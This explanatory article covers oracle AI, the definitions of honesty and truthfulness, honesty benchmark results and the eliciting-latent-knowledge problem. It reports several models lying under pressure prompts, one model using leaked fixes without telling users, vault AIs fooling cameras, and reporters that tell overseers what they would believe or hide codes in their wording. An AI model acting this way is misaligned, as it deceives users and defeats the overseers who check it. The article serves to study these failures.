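# Honesty and latent knowledge in plans for safe question-answering AI

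## Oracles and the success stories that rely on them

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that is meant to affect the world only through people acting on its answers to their questions. *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, all then at Oxford, examined the idea at length, and Bostrom returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They started from the worry that a machine far more intelligent than people could be hazardous if it were allowed to act freely. Its builders might be able to keep it from acting at all and still get useful answers from it, such as a drug design or a warning that a plan will go wrong.

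An AI that acts on its own needs value alignment, meaning that its goals match what people want closely enough that they could trust it without supervision. Nobody knows how to guarantee that. An oracle may only need to be honest, in the sense that it asserts what it represents as true. How much a safety plan can rely on an oracle's honesty depends on what exactly an oracle is and how people intend to use it.

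### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom sorted possible superintelligent systems into four "castes". An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world toward broad and possibly very long-range objectives. A tool is a system not designed to show goal-directed behaviour. Suppose a country is short of a medicine. An oracle could describe how to synthesise it, and a genie could run the factory until the order was complete. A sovereign in charge of public health might start production before anyone noticed the shortage. Planning software that ranks suppliers by cost and displays the list would be a tool.

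Very narrow oracles already exist. Bostrom's examples are the pocket calculator and, more loosely, the internet search engine. Another narrow oracle might answer only mathematics questions written in a formal language. The plans that interest safety researchers involve much more general oracles.

The idea of a tool owes most to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose 2012 argument Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 16* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reproduces at length. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and nothing in it pushes the driver to accept. Karnofsky described tools and agents as sharing a first step, which is to calculate the action that would maximise some quantity. A tool then displays the calculation, whereas an agent executes the action. (Whether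 very capable software could stay a tool in this sense is disputed.)

According to Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), which summarises Bostrom, an oracle could be either a tool without goals or a rational agent that can act only by answering. The difference matters a great deal for honesty, because a goalless oracle may be wrong but has no reason to mislead anyone, while an oracle with goals might choose its answers for what they will cause people to do.

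The castes hardly differ in what they ultimately make possible. A genie that receives only questions is an oracle for practical purposes, and an oracle can give step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done, or even write the source code for a genie. Bostrom argued that the real difference is in the precautions each caste allows. Builders can box an oracle by isolating it so that it affects the world only through a chosen output channel. Boxing is far less convincing for a genie with access to machinery and raw materials, and Bostrom doubted that trying it would gain much, since an oracle could print a blueprint for people to inspect first.

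The oracle's goal is also simpler to state. It should give truthful, non-manipulative answers and otherwise leave the world alone. This is still hard to specify, because builders would have to define "leave the world alone" in today's concepts. Bostrom pointed out that a superintelligent system might discover that some of those concepts rest on a mistake, as chemists did with phlogiston. The system would then have to follow the spirit of the rule using concepts its builders did not know. Bostrom did not conclude that oracles are the safest caste overall, partly because an oracle gives great power to whoever operates it.

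### Five success stories

A success story is a scenario in which a given kind of safe AI leads to a good long-run outcome. *AI Success Models*, a reference page from the forum LessWrong, contrasts these with threat models, stories about how AI might lead to major problems. The best-known collection of success stories is a 2019 post by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Dai noticed that researchers who all said they were working towards "safe and efficient AIs" often had quite different futures in mind, and described five of those futures.

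- **Sovereign Singleton.** An autonomous, superhumanly intelligent AI takes over the world and optimises it according to some specification of human values.
- **Pivotal Tool.** An oracle, or an AI that performs limited tasks, helps people carry out one decisive act and then waits for further instructions. One example in circulation was preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence.
- **Corrigible Contender.** A semi-autonomous AI has no long-term preferences of its own and follows the short-term preferences of its users, while competing with other AIs for resources and influence.
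- **Interim Quality-of-Life Improver.** World powers agree to limit AI while safety research continues, and in the meantime people use relatively safe, limited systems to cure diseases and solve pressing technical problems.
- **Research Assistant.** A project with a lead over its competitors uses AI to speed up its own research and so widens the lead.

Dai then rated the stories on several dimensions, calling the ratings for difficulty and for reliance on human safety subjective and inviting disagreement.

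| Story | Autonomy | Difficulty of the safety problems | Reliance on human safety | Capability lead needed | Controlled access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | High | Very high | Low | High | Yes |
| Pivotal Tool | Low | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Corrigible Contender | Medium | High | High | None | No |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Low | Low | Medium | None | Yes |
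| Research Assistant | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Yes |

"Controlled access" means that the story assumes only a few people can use the system. "Reliance on human safety" measures how far a good outcome depends on the people in charge keeping their judgement under conditions nobody has faced before. Dai's examples of what could go wrong include people gaining power faster than they develop morally, and philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

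Dai named oracles in two of the five stories. He described the Pivotal Tool as an oracle or a task-performing AI, and remarked in the discussion that work on safe oracle designs seemed to be motivated mainly by that story. He also listed an oracle as one possible form of the Research Assistant, which is a step toward one of the more definitive stories. Dai did not mention oracles for the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver, but an oracle could provide much of what that story promises by answering questions, for example by giving the structure of a drug that human chemists then make and test. This is also the only one of the five stories that assumes strong global coordination. An oracle cannot be the main AI in the remaining two, because a Sovereign Singleton has to act and a Corrigible Contender has to compete.

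All three stories with room for an oracle are rated low for autonomy, and none is rated above medium for difficulty. Part of the tradeoff is greater reliance on human safety. The Sovereign Singleton is the hardest story for safety research but relies least on people, while the Pivotal Tool is easier to build but relies heavily on its users. The AI researcher David Krueger disputed the Pivotal Tool's rating for reliance on human safety. He had imagined highly competent, safety-conscious users who give one careful command, such as to obtain the means of shutting down unsafe AI projects with as little disruption as possible. Another participant in the discussion replied that this makes human failings less likely to cause trouble, but the outcome still depends on people just as much. That seems right under Dai's definition, though Krueger's point still matters for estimating the chance of success.

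The stories also make different demands on the oracle's answers. A Research Assistant would give thousands of answers, many of which researchers could test in the laboratory, so they would have many chances to notice if it habitually misled them. The Pivotal Tool might give only a handful of answers, perhaps a single design, that people have to act on before they can test it.

### Questions that ask for a prediction and questions that ask for a plan

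A prediction question asks an oracle what would happen if people carried out a given plan *a*. Formally, it asks for P(*O* | *a*), the probability of some outcome *O* if they do. A problem question asks how people can achieve a given outcome *O*, which means finding a plan *a* that makes P(*O* | *a*) high.

Honesty is more useful when an oracle is asked for predictions than when it is asked for plans. If a city council asks how a new toll would affect traffic, an honest, well-informed answer gives it what it needs. If the council asks how to end traffic jams, "ban all vehicles" is one of many true answers, and honesty alone does not pick out the one the council would be glad to have followed. Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for a solution that meets the stated criterion in a way the person who stated it never intended. This can happen with an oracle as well as with a genie,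 because people may follow the oracle's instructions themselves.

The system's search target also matters when it answers a problem question. In *Superintelligence 16*, Grace uses the stock example of an AI asked for a way to make many paperclips. The AI could search for a plan that would produce many paperclips if people followed it, or for a string of words that would lead to many paperclips once people had read it. The second search favours persuasive wording, since a plan that people reject produces nothing. The first search doesn't have this bias, because it selects a productive plan even if the plan sounds terrible. Readers might still overlook a harmful side effect of that plan, but the search has not selected the plan for hiding it.

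An obvious remedy is to combine the two sorts of question, so that the council asks for a plan and then asks what would happen if it went ahead. This helps, but somebody has to think of the right follow-up question, and a full description of the future is too long for anyone to read. Grace raises this difficulty about genies that offer a preview of their actions, and it also applies to oracles. The system must summarise, and if it has a mistaken picture of what people care about, it may leave out the detail that would have made them stop, without asserting anything false. Asking only prediction questions avoids some of this, but people must then invent every plan themselves, which gives up much of the reason for building an oracle.

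### The strong and the weak form of the thesis

The thesis that oracle plans depend above all on honesty has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, honesty is all such a plan needs, so a capable system that only answers questions, and answers them honestly, can lead to a good outcome without anyone solving value alignment. In the weak form, honesty is the first thing the plan needs, because the other safeguards depend on it, but the plan may need more.

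An honest oracle whose answers still led to disaster would refute the strong form, and the traffic example hints at how that might happen. The weak form would fail if oracle plans could do just as well when nobody could count on honest answers. As a partial exception, Bostrom noted that people can use even an untrustworthy oracle for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with many mathematical proofs. For other questions, the case for the weak form is fairly direct. An engineer who is uneasy about an oracle's blueprint can ask about its side effects, but if the oracle is dishonest, the engineer has no more reason to trust the second answer than the first.

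People have long made the cruder claim that answering questions is safe in itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes, said that anyone who reinvents the oracle usually begins by suggesting that if the AI just answered questions, "then it wouldn't need to be Friendly" (his word for an AI with good values). He replied that a system able to give superintelligent answers has to decide what to learn, how to process it and which answer to pick from an enormous space of possible ones. All of that is optimisation towards some target, even if answering a question feels to people as though it involves no goal.

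That reply works against the crude claim. The strong form survives because it requires honesty as well as the question-and-answer format, but it also needs the premise that the system really is an oracle, affecting the world only through its answers. Bostrom described how this premise could fail. A powerful search for an answer might include a plan for the search itself, and that plan might begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone likely to interrupt, even if the final answer were honest.

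### What current models are trained to do, and how people use them

The systems that might serve as oracles today are language models, and their training does not aim directly at honesty. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic method, minimising prediction error, to which developers have since added several stages. In the basic method, a model reads a vast amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty.

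Later stages include fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or completes a task, a grader (a person, another model or an automatic test) scores the result, and training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Prediction training favours text that resembles what people wrote, while reward training favours text that the grader scores highly. Both often produce true answers, but neither uses a score that directly measures whether an answer matches what the model itself represents as true.

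The same trained model can serve as something close to an oracle or as an agent. It is roughly an oracle if a person reads its replies and nothing else happens, and an agent if developers connect it to software that lets it run commands, edit files and work through a long task. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of OpenAI's agent, Codex, with that of its chatbot, ChatGPT. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's staff generated with the two products. The share was 63.3% among outside organisations and 16.5% among individual customers.

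But only 17.3% of active users in outside organisations and fewer than 1% of individual users used Codex over four weeks. So although agents now do most of the work by volume at the leading company and among its business customers, most individuals still ask a chatbot questions. Even the chatbot is not purely an oracle, since 21.9% of ChatGPT turns in one week in June called at least one external tool. eWeek's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* reports a similar pattern by volume, using figures from the investment firm a16z. However, about 85% of the usage in those figures involved cached input, which is much cheaper than fresh text.

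The change has been quick. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the average employee there spent less than a tenth of their tokens on Codex through August 2025, and more than 85% by the following June. In *Superintelligence 16*, Grace had given a reason to expect such a shift. A tool keeps a person involved in every decision, so if people are slow and scarce compared with AI, there may be strong pressure to automate the decisions too. Oracle plans require people to resist that pressure, at least for the decisions that safety depends on.

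## Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and informativeness

The thesis about oracle plans singles out honesty, but someone who asks an oracle a question usually also wants the answer to be correct, useful and given with the right degree of confidence. An oracle can have any of these properties without the others, so a plan that relies on an oracle has to specify which ones it needs.

### Four definitions and five answers

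For any statement *S* that a system might make:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states *S*, *S* is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states *S*, it believes *S*, meaning that it represents *S* as true.
- A system is calibrated if, among the statements to which it gives probability *p*, a share *p* turn out true.
- An answer is informative if, supposing it is true, it settles what the person wanted to know in a form the person can use.

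The definitions of truthfulness and honesty come from *Truthful AI* by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021). They call a system undeluded if everything it believes is true, and a system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. In practice, they call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, because nobody can avoid every mistake, but they thought complete honesty might be possible.

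Suppose an engineer asks an oracle whether a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry.

| Answer | Truthful? | Honest? | Informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error: the oracle believes the bridge is strong enough and says so, but it is too weak | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lucky lie: the oracle believes the bridge is too weak and says it is strong enough, which it is | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Undetermined", the oracle's reply to every question | Only if the evidence really settles nothing | Only if the oracle has no answer | No |
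| Overload: the correct stress at each of ten million points in the bridge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refusal: the oracle declines to answer | Yes | Yes | No |

The refusal passes the first two tests only because it asserts nothing. The answer "undetermined" does make a claim about the evidence, so an oracle that gives it after working out that the bridge will collapse is lying.

A lie can be true by accident, but a long run of such lies is very unlikely. If an oracle's beliefs are right on nine yes-or-no questions in ten, a lie is true only when the oracle is mistaken, and the chance of this happening with ten independent lies in a row is one in ten billion. This is why Evans and colleagues could write that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest, even though the definition of truthfulness does not require honesty.

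Calibration is not in the table because it describes a series of answers rather than a single one. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, an oracle that announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but it tells people only the average. If a second oracle announces 55% on half the days and 5% on the rest, and rain follows at exactly those rates, it is also calibrated and much more informative. The −log *p* penalty used in training language models reflects this difference, averaging about 0.61 for the first oracle and 0.44 for the second. Calibration doesn't guarantee honesty either. The first oracle might believe on a particular morning that rain is 95% likely, still announce 30%, and remain calibrated over the long run. An honest oracle can also be badly calibrated if it is overconfident.

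### Withholding and lying

A refusal and a lie can leave the engineer equally ignorant about the bridge, but after a refusal the engineer knows the question is still unanswered. This is one reason to treat withholding as a lesser fault than lying. The standard that Evans and colleagues proposed would almost never require an AI to disclose anything.

Withholding can still mislead when people take silence to mean that there is nothing to report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of this kind. Anthropic gave the model programming tasks whose solutions had leaked into the files it could read, for example in a newer release of the same software. The model used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A final message that leaves out where the fix came from need not contain a single false statement, so the model could do this and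 still meet the definition of honesty. Most users would want to know all the same, since a copied fix is no evidence that the model can repair the next fault. (An oracle could also mislead people by carefully selecting which truths to tell, which is a harder problem.)

### A standard that outsiders can judge

Evans and colleagues recommended that regulators and developers hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, mainly because truthfulness is easier to evaluate than honesty. An evaluator can judge truthfulness by comparing a statement with the world, but judging honesty requires knowing what the system believes, and it is not always clear that a system has beliefs at all. A developer could also escape an honesty rule by building a system too opaque for anyone to interpret. Training might produce such a system unintentionally if lying freely earned a higher reward.

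*Truthful AI* also raises the concern that a system could state falsehoods without being dishonest. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that other staff know to be untrue, and an AI made of many interacting parts could do the same. If training rewards stating a falsehood but penalises dishonesty, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which the paper calls "strategic delusion". A developer might even induce this delusion on purpose, only while the system is talking to customers.

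Evaluators do not always know what is true, so the proposed rule is to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. The acceptable risk depends on the context and on how confident the statement sounds. An AI could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. The proposal defines a lie, without reference to belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little regard for truth.

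This is a sensible standard for products that millions of people use to look things up. It suits oracles less well, because applying it requires someone who can find out the truth, and people most want an oracle for questions they cannot settle themselves. Evans and colleagues compared an evaluator in the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer asked to judge whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. The negligence test also weakens if the oracle is the most capable system in existence, since there may be no comparable system that could have spotted the error.

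A system can be honest even when its evaluator doesn't already know the answer, and honesty makes its mistakes easier to catch. Evans and colleagues suggested that users could question a system from several angles and check whether its answers agree, a procedure they called truthfulness amplification. This works well against honest errors, which are unlikely to agree across different questions, but a system that lies strategically could keep its answers consistent.

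Judging whether a system is honest requires access to its beliefs. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with a language model that is asked what happens if someone breaks a mirror and replies "seven years of bad luck". The same model might well call this a superstition if asked whether it is true. It is not obvious which reply shows what the model believes. Developers can't easily solve the problem by rewarding true answers, because a model may instead learn to say whatever the questioner would think is true. Finding a good account of an AI's beliefs is itself a research problem. According to Evans and colleagues, such an account should predict what the AI does in situations where it acts competently, and should correspond to the computations that cause its behaviour.

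### What an accurate answer already requires

If we could score every answer for accuracy, an oracle trained only on that score could do perfectly by sticking to trivial truths or by refusing to answer whenever it was unsure.

One remedy is to reward correct answers, penalise wrong ones and give zero for abstaining. If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses *k* points, an oracle that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from answering. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 1, the oracle should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and with *k* = 9 it should be at least 90% sure. Anthropic scores factual questions with *k* = 1. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, so its net score of 0.57 was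 very similar.

This addresses the oracle that never commits to an answer, but not the one that replies with ten million stresses. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people want informative accuracy from an oracle, and that this already requires a grasp of human concepts. A town that asks how a new dam will affect its valley wants to hear about flooded houses and lost farmland, not the valley's average colour as seen from space, though an answer about either could be true. To choose well among true answers, an oracle needs to know what people mean by their question and which differences matter to them.

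Those who think an oracle needs human values are therefore partly right, because it must at least represent what people care about. But it doesn't have to care about those things itself, just as a market researcher can predict what customers want without wanting it too. Armstrong and colleagues considered informative accuracy hard to specify but still easier than encoding human values in full. One reason to agree is that the oracle can report both the flooded houses and the electricity, and leave the town to weigh them.

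The concession is larger when people ask for a plan. Someone who asks for the best site for a dam, and not just how many houses it would flood, leaves the oracle to judge much of what matters. The claim that honesty is all an oracle plan needs looks weakest in such cases.

### Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

Many tests that developers have presented as tests of honesty measure knowledge, so a better-informed model looks more honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two. Their test has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the claim, for instance by privately giving it some facts and encouraging it to tell the user something different.

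In most examples, the researchers also ask about the claim three times in neutral terms to find out what the model believes. For yes-or-no claims, they add two related questions. If the replies conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Another language model then extracts the claim made under pressure (*S*) and the belief (*B*), and a program compares them. The model has lied if *S* differs from *B*, and it is inaccurate if *B* differs from the truth. Evasive replies go into a separate category. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

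They tested 30 widely used models. OpenAI's GPT-4o had accurate beliefs in 78.6% of cases, but it lied in 44.5% and was explicitly honest in 21.8%. In the rest, it was evasive or lacked a belief. xAI's Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was explicitly honest most often, in 47.6% of cases, but still lied in 26.6%. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

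The safer reading is that larger models know more but are not more honest. The results do not show that larger models are by nature less honest, because the honesty score is the share of cases in which a model does not lie, so models that know little do well on it. A very small version of Meta's Llama had the lowest lie rate (13.1%) and also the lowest rate of explicit honesty (13.9%). When Ren and colleagues left out cases where a model had no belief, the negative correlation between model size and honesty score became weaker. It disappeared when they also ran each prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once.

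Scores have since risen a great deal. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, gives the "thinking" version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet 82.13 and the later Claude Sonnet 4 95.33, although evasion and missing beliefs still account for roughly 25–35% of responses across models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored lower than the Claude models released since then, because it was more likely to follow system prompts that asked for falsehoods, such as that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning described the claims as false but "low-harm".

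Whether that is lying depends on what counts as an assertion. xAI now uses a corrected version of the test that does not count obvious role-play. On this version, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67%, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90%. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that an earlier model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a rate of 71.9%, above xAI's 50% limit. Both the models and the grading differ, so these figures do not show how much of the fall comes from better behaviour.

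A more basic limit for oracle plans is that MASK determines what a model believes by asking it. A model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would count as mistaken, not as lying. High scores are therefore good evidence that a model will not change its answers under pressure, but much weaker evidence that its answers without pressure match what it knows.

### What each success story needs

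A Research Assistant can be useful even if it makes many sincere errors. If 5% of its 1,000 suggestions are wrong at random, testing 100 of them will reveal about five mistakes and give researchers a fair idea of the overall rate. If the wrong suggestions are strategic, and all fall among those that nobody can test, the same check will find none of them. Honesty therefore matters more than truthfulness in this story. Calibration matters too, because researchers have to decide which suggestions deserve laboratory time, and current models still need to improve at it. An assessment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, found the model highly capable at literature review but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". Misjudging novelty wastes time, but researchers can discover the problem and allow for it.

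The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver is in a similar position wherever trials can test the answers. A trial can show a drug's effect on blood pressure within weeks, but people would have to rely on the oracle to mention any harm it knows of that takes twenty years to appear, so withholding that information could do as much damage as lying.

Users of the Pivotal Tool may have to act on an untested answer, and a sincere mistake could then be as disastrous as a lie, so the answer has to be true as well as honest. Calibration offers some protection, since an estimated 60% chance of success gives users a reason to hold back. But an oracle that is well calibrated on thousands of ordinary questions may be poorly calibrated on a question unlike any of them.

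## Eliciting latent knowledge: why an oracle may say what people would believe

Developers can train and test honesty, like calibration, only on questions whose answers they can find out. On those questions, an oracle that reports what it knows can look the same as one that says whatever people would believe, and nobody will notice the difference until someone asks about something people would be wrong about.

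Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but does not necessarily report. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the model to report this information even when people cannot check the answer.

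### The SmartVault

The running example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and many moving parts that can work together to stop a thief. The owner does not know how to operate them all and so trains an AI to do it.

The core of this AI is a predictor. Given what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video gets a high rating. The search makes the vault an agent, but the predictor on its own is close to an oracle, and the ELK problem is about the predictor.

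People rate plans by what the video shows, so a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera scores as well as one that keeps the thief out. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a sophisticated enough plan could fool them all, and Christiano and colleagues did not want owners to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

But if the predictor correctly forecasts that the video will keep showing a diamond after a theft, something in its calculations must reflect the trick. To let the owner ask about it, developers add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

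The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases that people understand. Developers could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and shows up on the video. People label each case, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. Developers hope the reporter will also answer honestly when a much more capable AI runs the vault. This seems plausible at first, because the predictor already represents what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words.

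### Two reporters with the same score

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node is a fact that could take several values, and arrows show which facts depend directly on which others. The probability of a complete description of the world is the product of one term per node:

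P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ)

A node's "parents" are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. After seeing the values of some nodes, a reasoner can work out probabilities for the values of the rest.

The two nets may have different nodes. The predictor's net might have a node for what is at each point in space, while a person's net has a single node for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". A reporter could get from the predictor's net to the person's in two ways.

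A direct translator computes each human node from the predictor's nodes, so it fills in what people should believe. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and sets the person's node to match. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and fills in what people would believe based on them.

Suppose people think that one reassuring video in 1,000 hides a theft. After watching a reassuring video, they are 99.9% sure that the diamond is safe, so the human simulator answers "safe". The predictor's own calculations include the picture in front of the camera and might give a 99% chance of theft, so the direct translator answers "stolen".

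Suppose the training set has 10,000 easy cases, and the loss is the share of answers that disagree with the human label. In one version, every label is right. In the other, a thief has left a good glass copy in a single case, and the labellers have mistaken it for the diamond.

| Cases | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easy cases with correct labels | Matches all 10,000 (loss 0) | Matches all 10,000 (loss 0) |
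| The same cases with one theft labelled "safe" | Matches 9,999 (loss 0.0001) | Matches all 10,000 (loss 0) |
| Ten hidden thefts after training | "Stolen" ten times | "Safe" ten times |

Both reporters fit the training data equally well if every label is correct. But one mistaken judgement by the labellers makes the human simulator fit better, because it makes the same mistake. (If someone had just pressed the wrong key, both reporters would disagree with the label and neither would gain.) More data doesn't necessarily help. If people labelled the ten hidden thefts from the video, they would write "safe" every time and push training further towards the human simulator.

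*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves general versions of both results. The paper calls a system robustly capable if its answers earn the best possible score across a whole range of situations. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any robustly capable system over another may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

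The theorem about mistakes assumes perfect optimisation, and real training may stop long before it removes a loss of 0.0001. The theorem about perfect feedback shows only that the simulator is possible, not how likely it is. But both theorems apply to systems that are not agents, and they hold even if the system and the people describe the world with exactly the same variables. Neither rules out a method that chooses between systems with equal scores by examining how each one arrives at its answers.

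### What a solution has to achieve

A solution to ELK should add question answering to an existing model without needing much more computation or making the model much worse at its original task. The main condition is that the model never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

This is less demanding than honesty on every question. Christiano and colleagues limited the problem to narrow elicitation, meaning honest answers to questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer, and they argued that this might be enough to use powerful AI safely. They had no formal definition of "knows" and did not expect one before somebody solved the problem. They offered a set of informal tests instead. Suppose a thief has swapped the diamond for a copy and the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room. The tests for whether the model knew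 better are roughly these:

- The question is about something definite in the world, and the two possible answers are very different.
- The presence of the diamond has observable effects that people more or less understand.
- The model can predict how people use words like "diamond" and "in the room", even in hypothetical cases, and it answers correctly when people can tell what happened.
- Where the diamond is makes a difference to the best prediction.
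- Some feature of the model's calculations reliably tracks where the diamond is, and the model predicts better because of it.
- In this particular case, that feature makes the model's predictions fit a world without the diamond much better than a world with it.

A model could pass all of these tests and still, on reflection, not really know. The tests are meant to identify clear failures, and every training method that Christiano and colleagues considered had one.

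### Matching the model's concepts to human ones

A direct translator needs something like a dictionary between the model's concepts and ours. Finding the right one is called ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of concepts that a system uses to describe the world. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the dictionary is easy to write. It would be harder for a model that made long-range forecasts from patterns in how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy mismatches, in which parts of a model's calculations are useful but match no concept that people would recognise.

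One of their examples involves people who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI that models viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks the AI whether miasma was present. "Yes" is arguably the best translation, because something at the party caused the pattern of illness that people explain by miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, "yes" would be wrong, even though people would see the same ten patients and might draw the same conclusion. The researchers considered the idea of miasma too vague to make this a fair test of a proposed solution, but the example shows that a good translation has to depend on what caused the things people see.

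They were unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty this problem accounts for, and mentioned both 50% and 5%. Another part might come from models that run their own searches or learning internally, and so contain further models with their own latent knowledge.

### Proposed fixes and the cases that defeat them

ARC studied possible solutions as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" looks for a coherent situation in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter.

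One proposal was to get better labels by having a person operate the vault, try to fool onlookers, and then label the case, knowing what really happened. A reporter that imitates the onlookers will get some of these cases wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an ideal onlooker. If there are 100 software flaws that a person could think of exploiting, this reporter checks for all 100, so it matches the operator's labels. But it will miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more science first, but an AI that can discover and explain such facts might cost far more to train than the predictor.

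Another proposal was to penalise complexity, so that training minimises

average loss + *λ* × complexity,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only has to locate human concepts inside the predictor. If the direct translator is simpler, this could even make up for the wrong label in the example above, as long as *λ* times the difference in complexity is more than 0.0001.

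The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. Suppose the human simulator takes a million numbers to describe and the direct translator takes 200,000, so the penalty favours the direct translator. If a later predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, the direct translator might need five million numbers. The human simulator would still need one million because people have not changed, so the penalty would favour the human simulator.

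The builder can also use the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor can calculate that a thief has taken the diamond before it calculates everything the camera will show, and the human simulator needs the video. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that rely on late stages of the calculation. In the breaker's counterexample, a careful robber first rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either the truth or what people will believe can say "safe" at that point, so it gets a smaller penalty than an honest reporter, which has to wait.

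These counterexamples describe failures that are possible but not necessarily likely. ARC rejected a method if it failed in even one coherent case, because the group wanted something that would keep working for systems more capable than any that people can test. A method that fails on paper might still work on real models, and only experiments can settle that. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at about 50%.

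ARC then invited the public to play the builder in a contest held in January and February 2022. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest drew 197 proposals and that ARC awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but it did not have to solve ELK.

Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. If two situations produce the same video, the human simulator gives the same answer to both, while the direct translator can tell them apart. But a bad reporter can also vary its answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories people would find believable.

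A more popular idea was to reward answers that help another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A reporter could then score well by hiding a code in its choice of words. Developers can restrict the wording and require consistent answers, but the reporter could still hide the code in claims about details that nobody can observe, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

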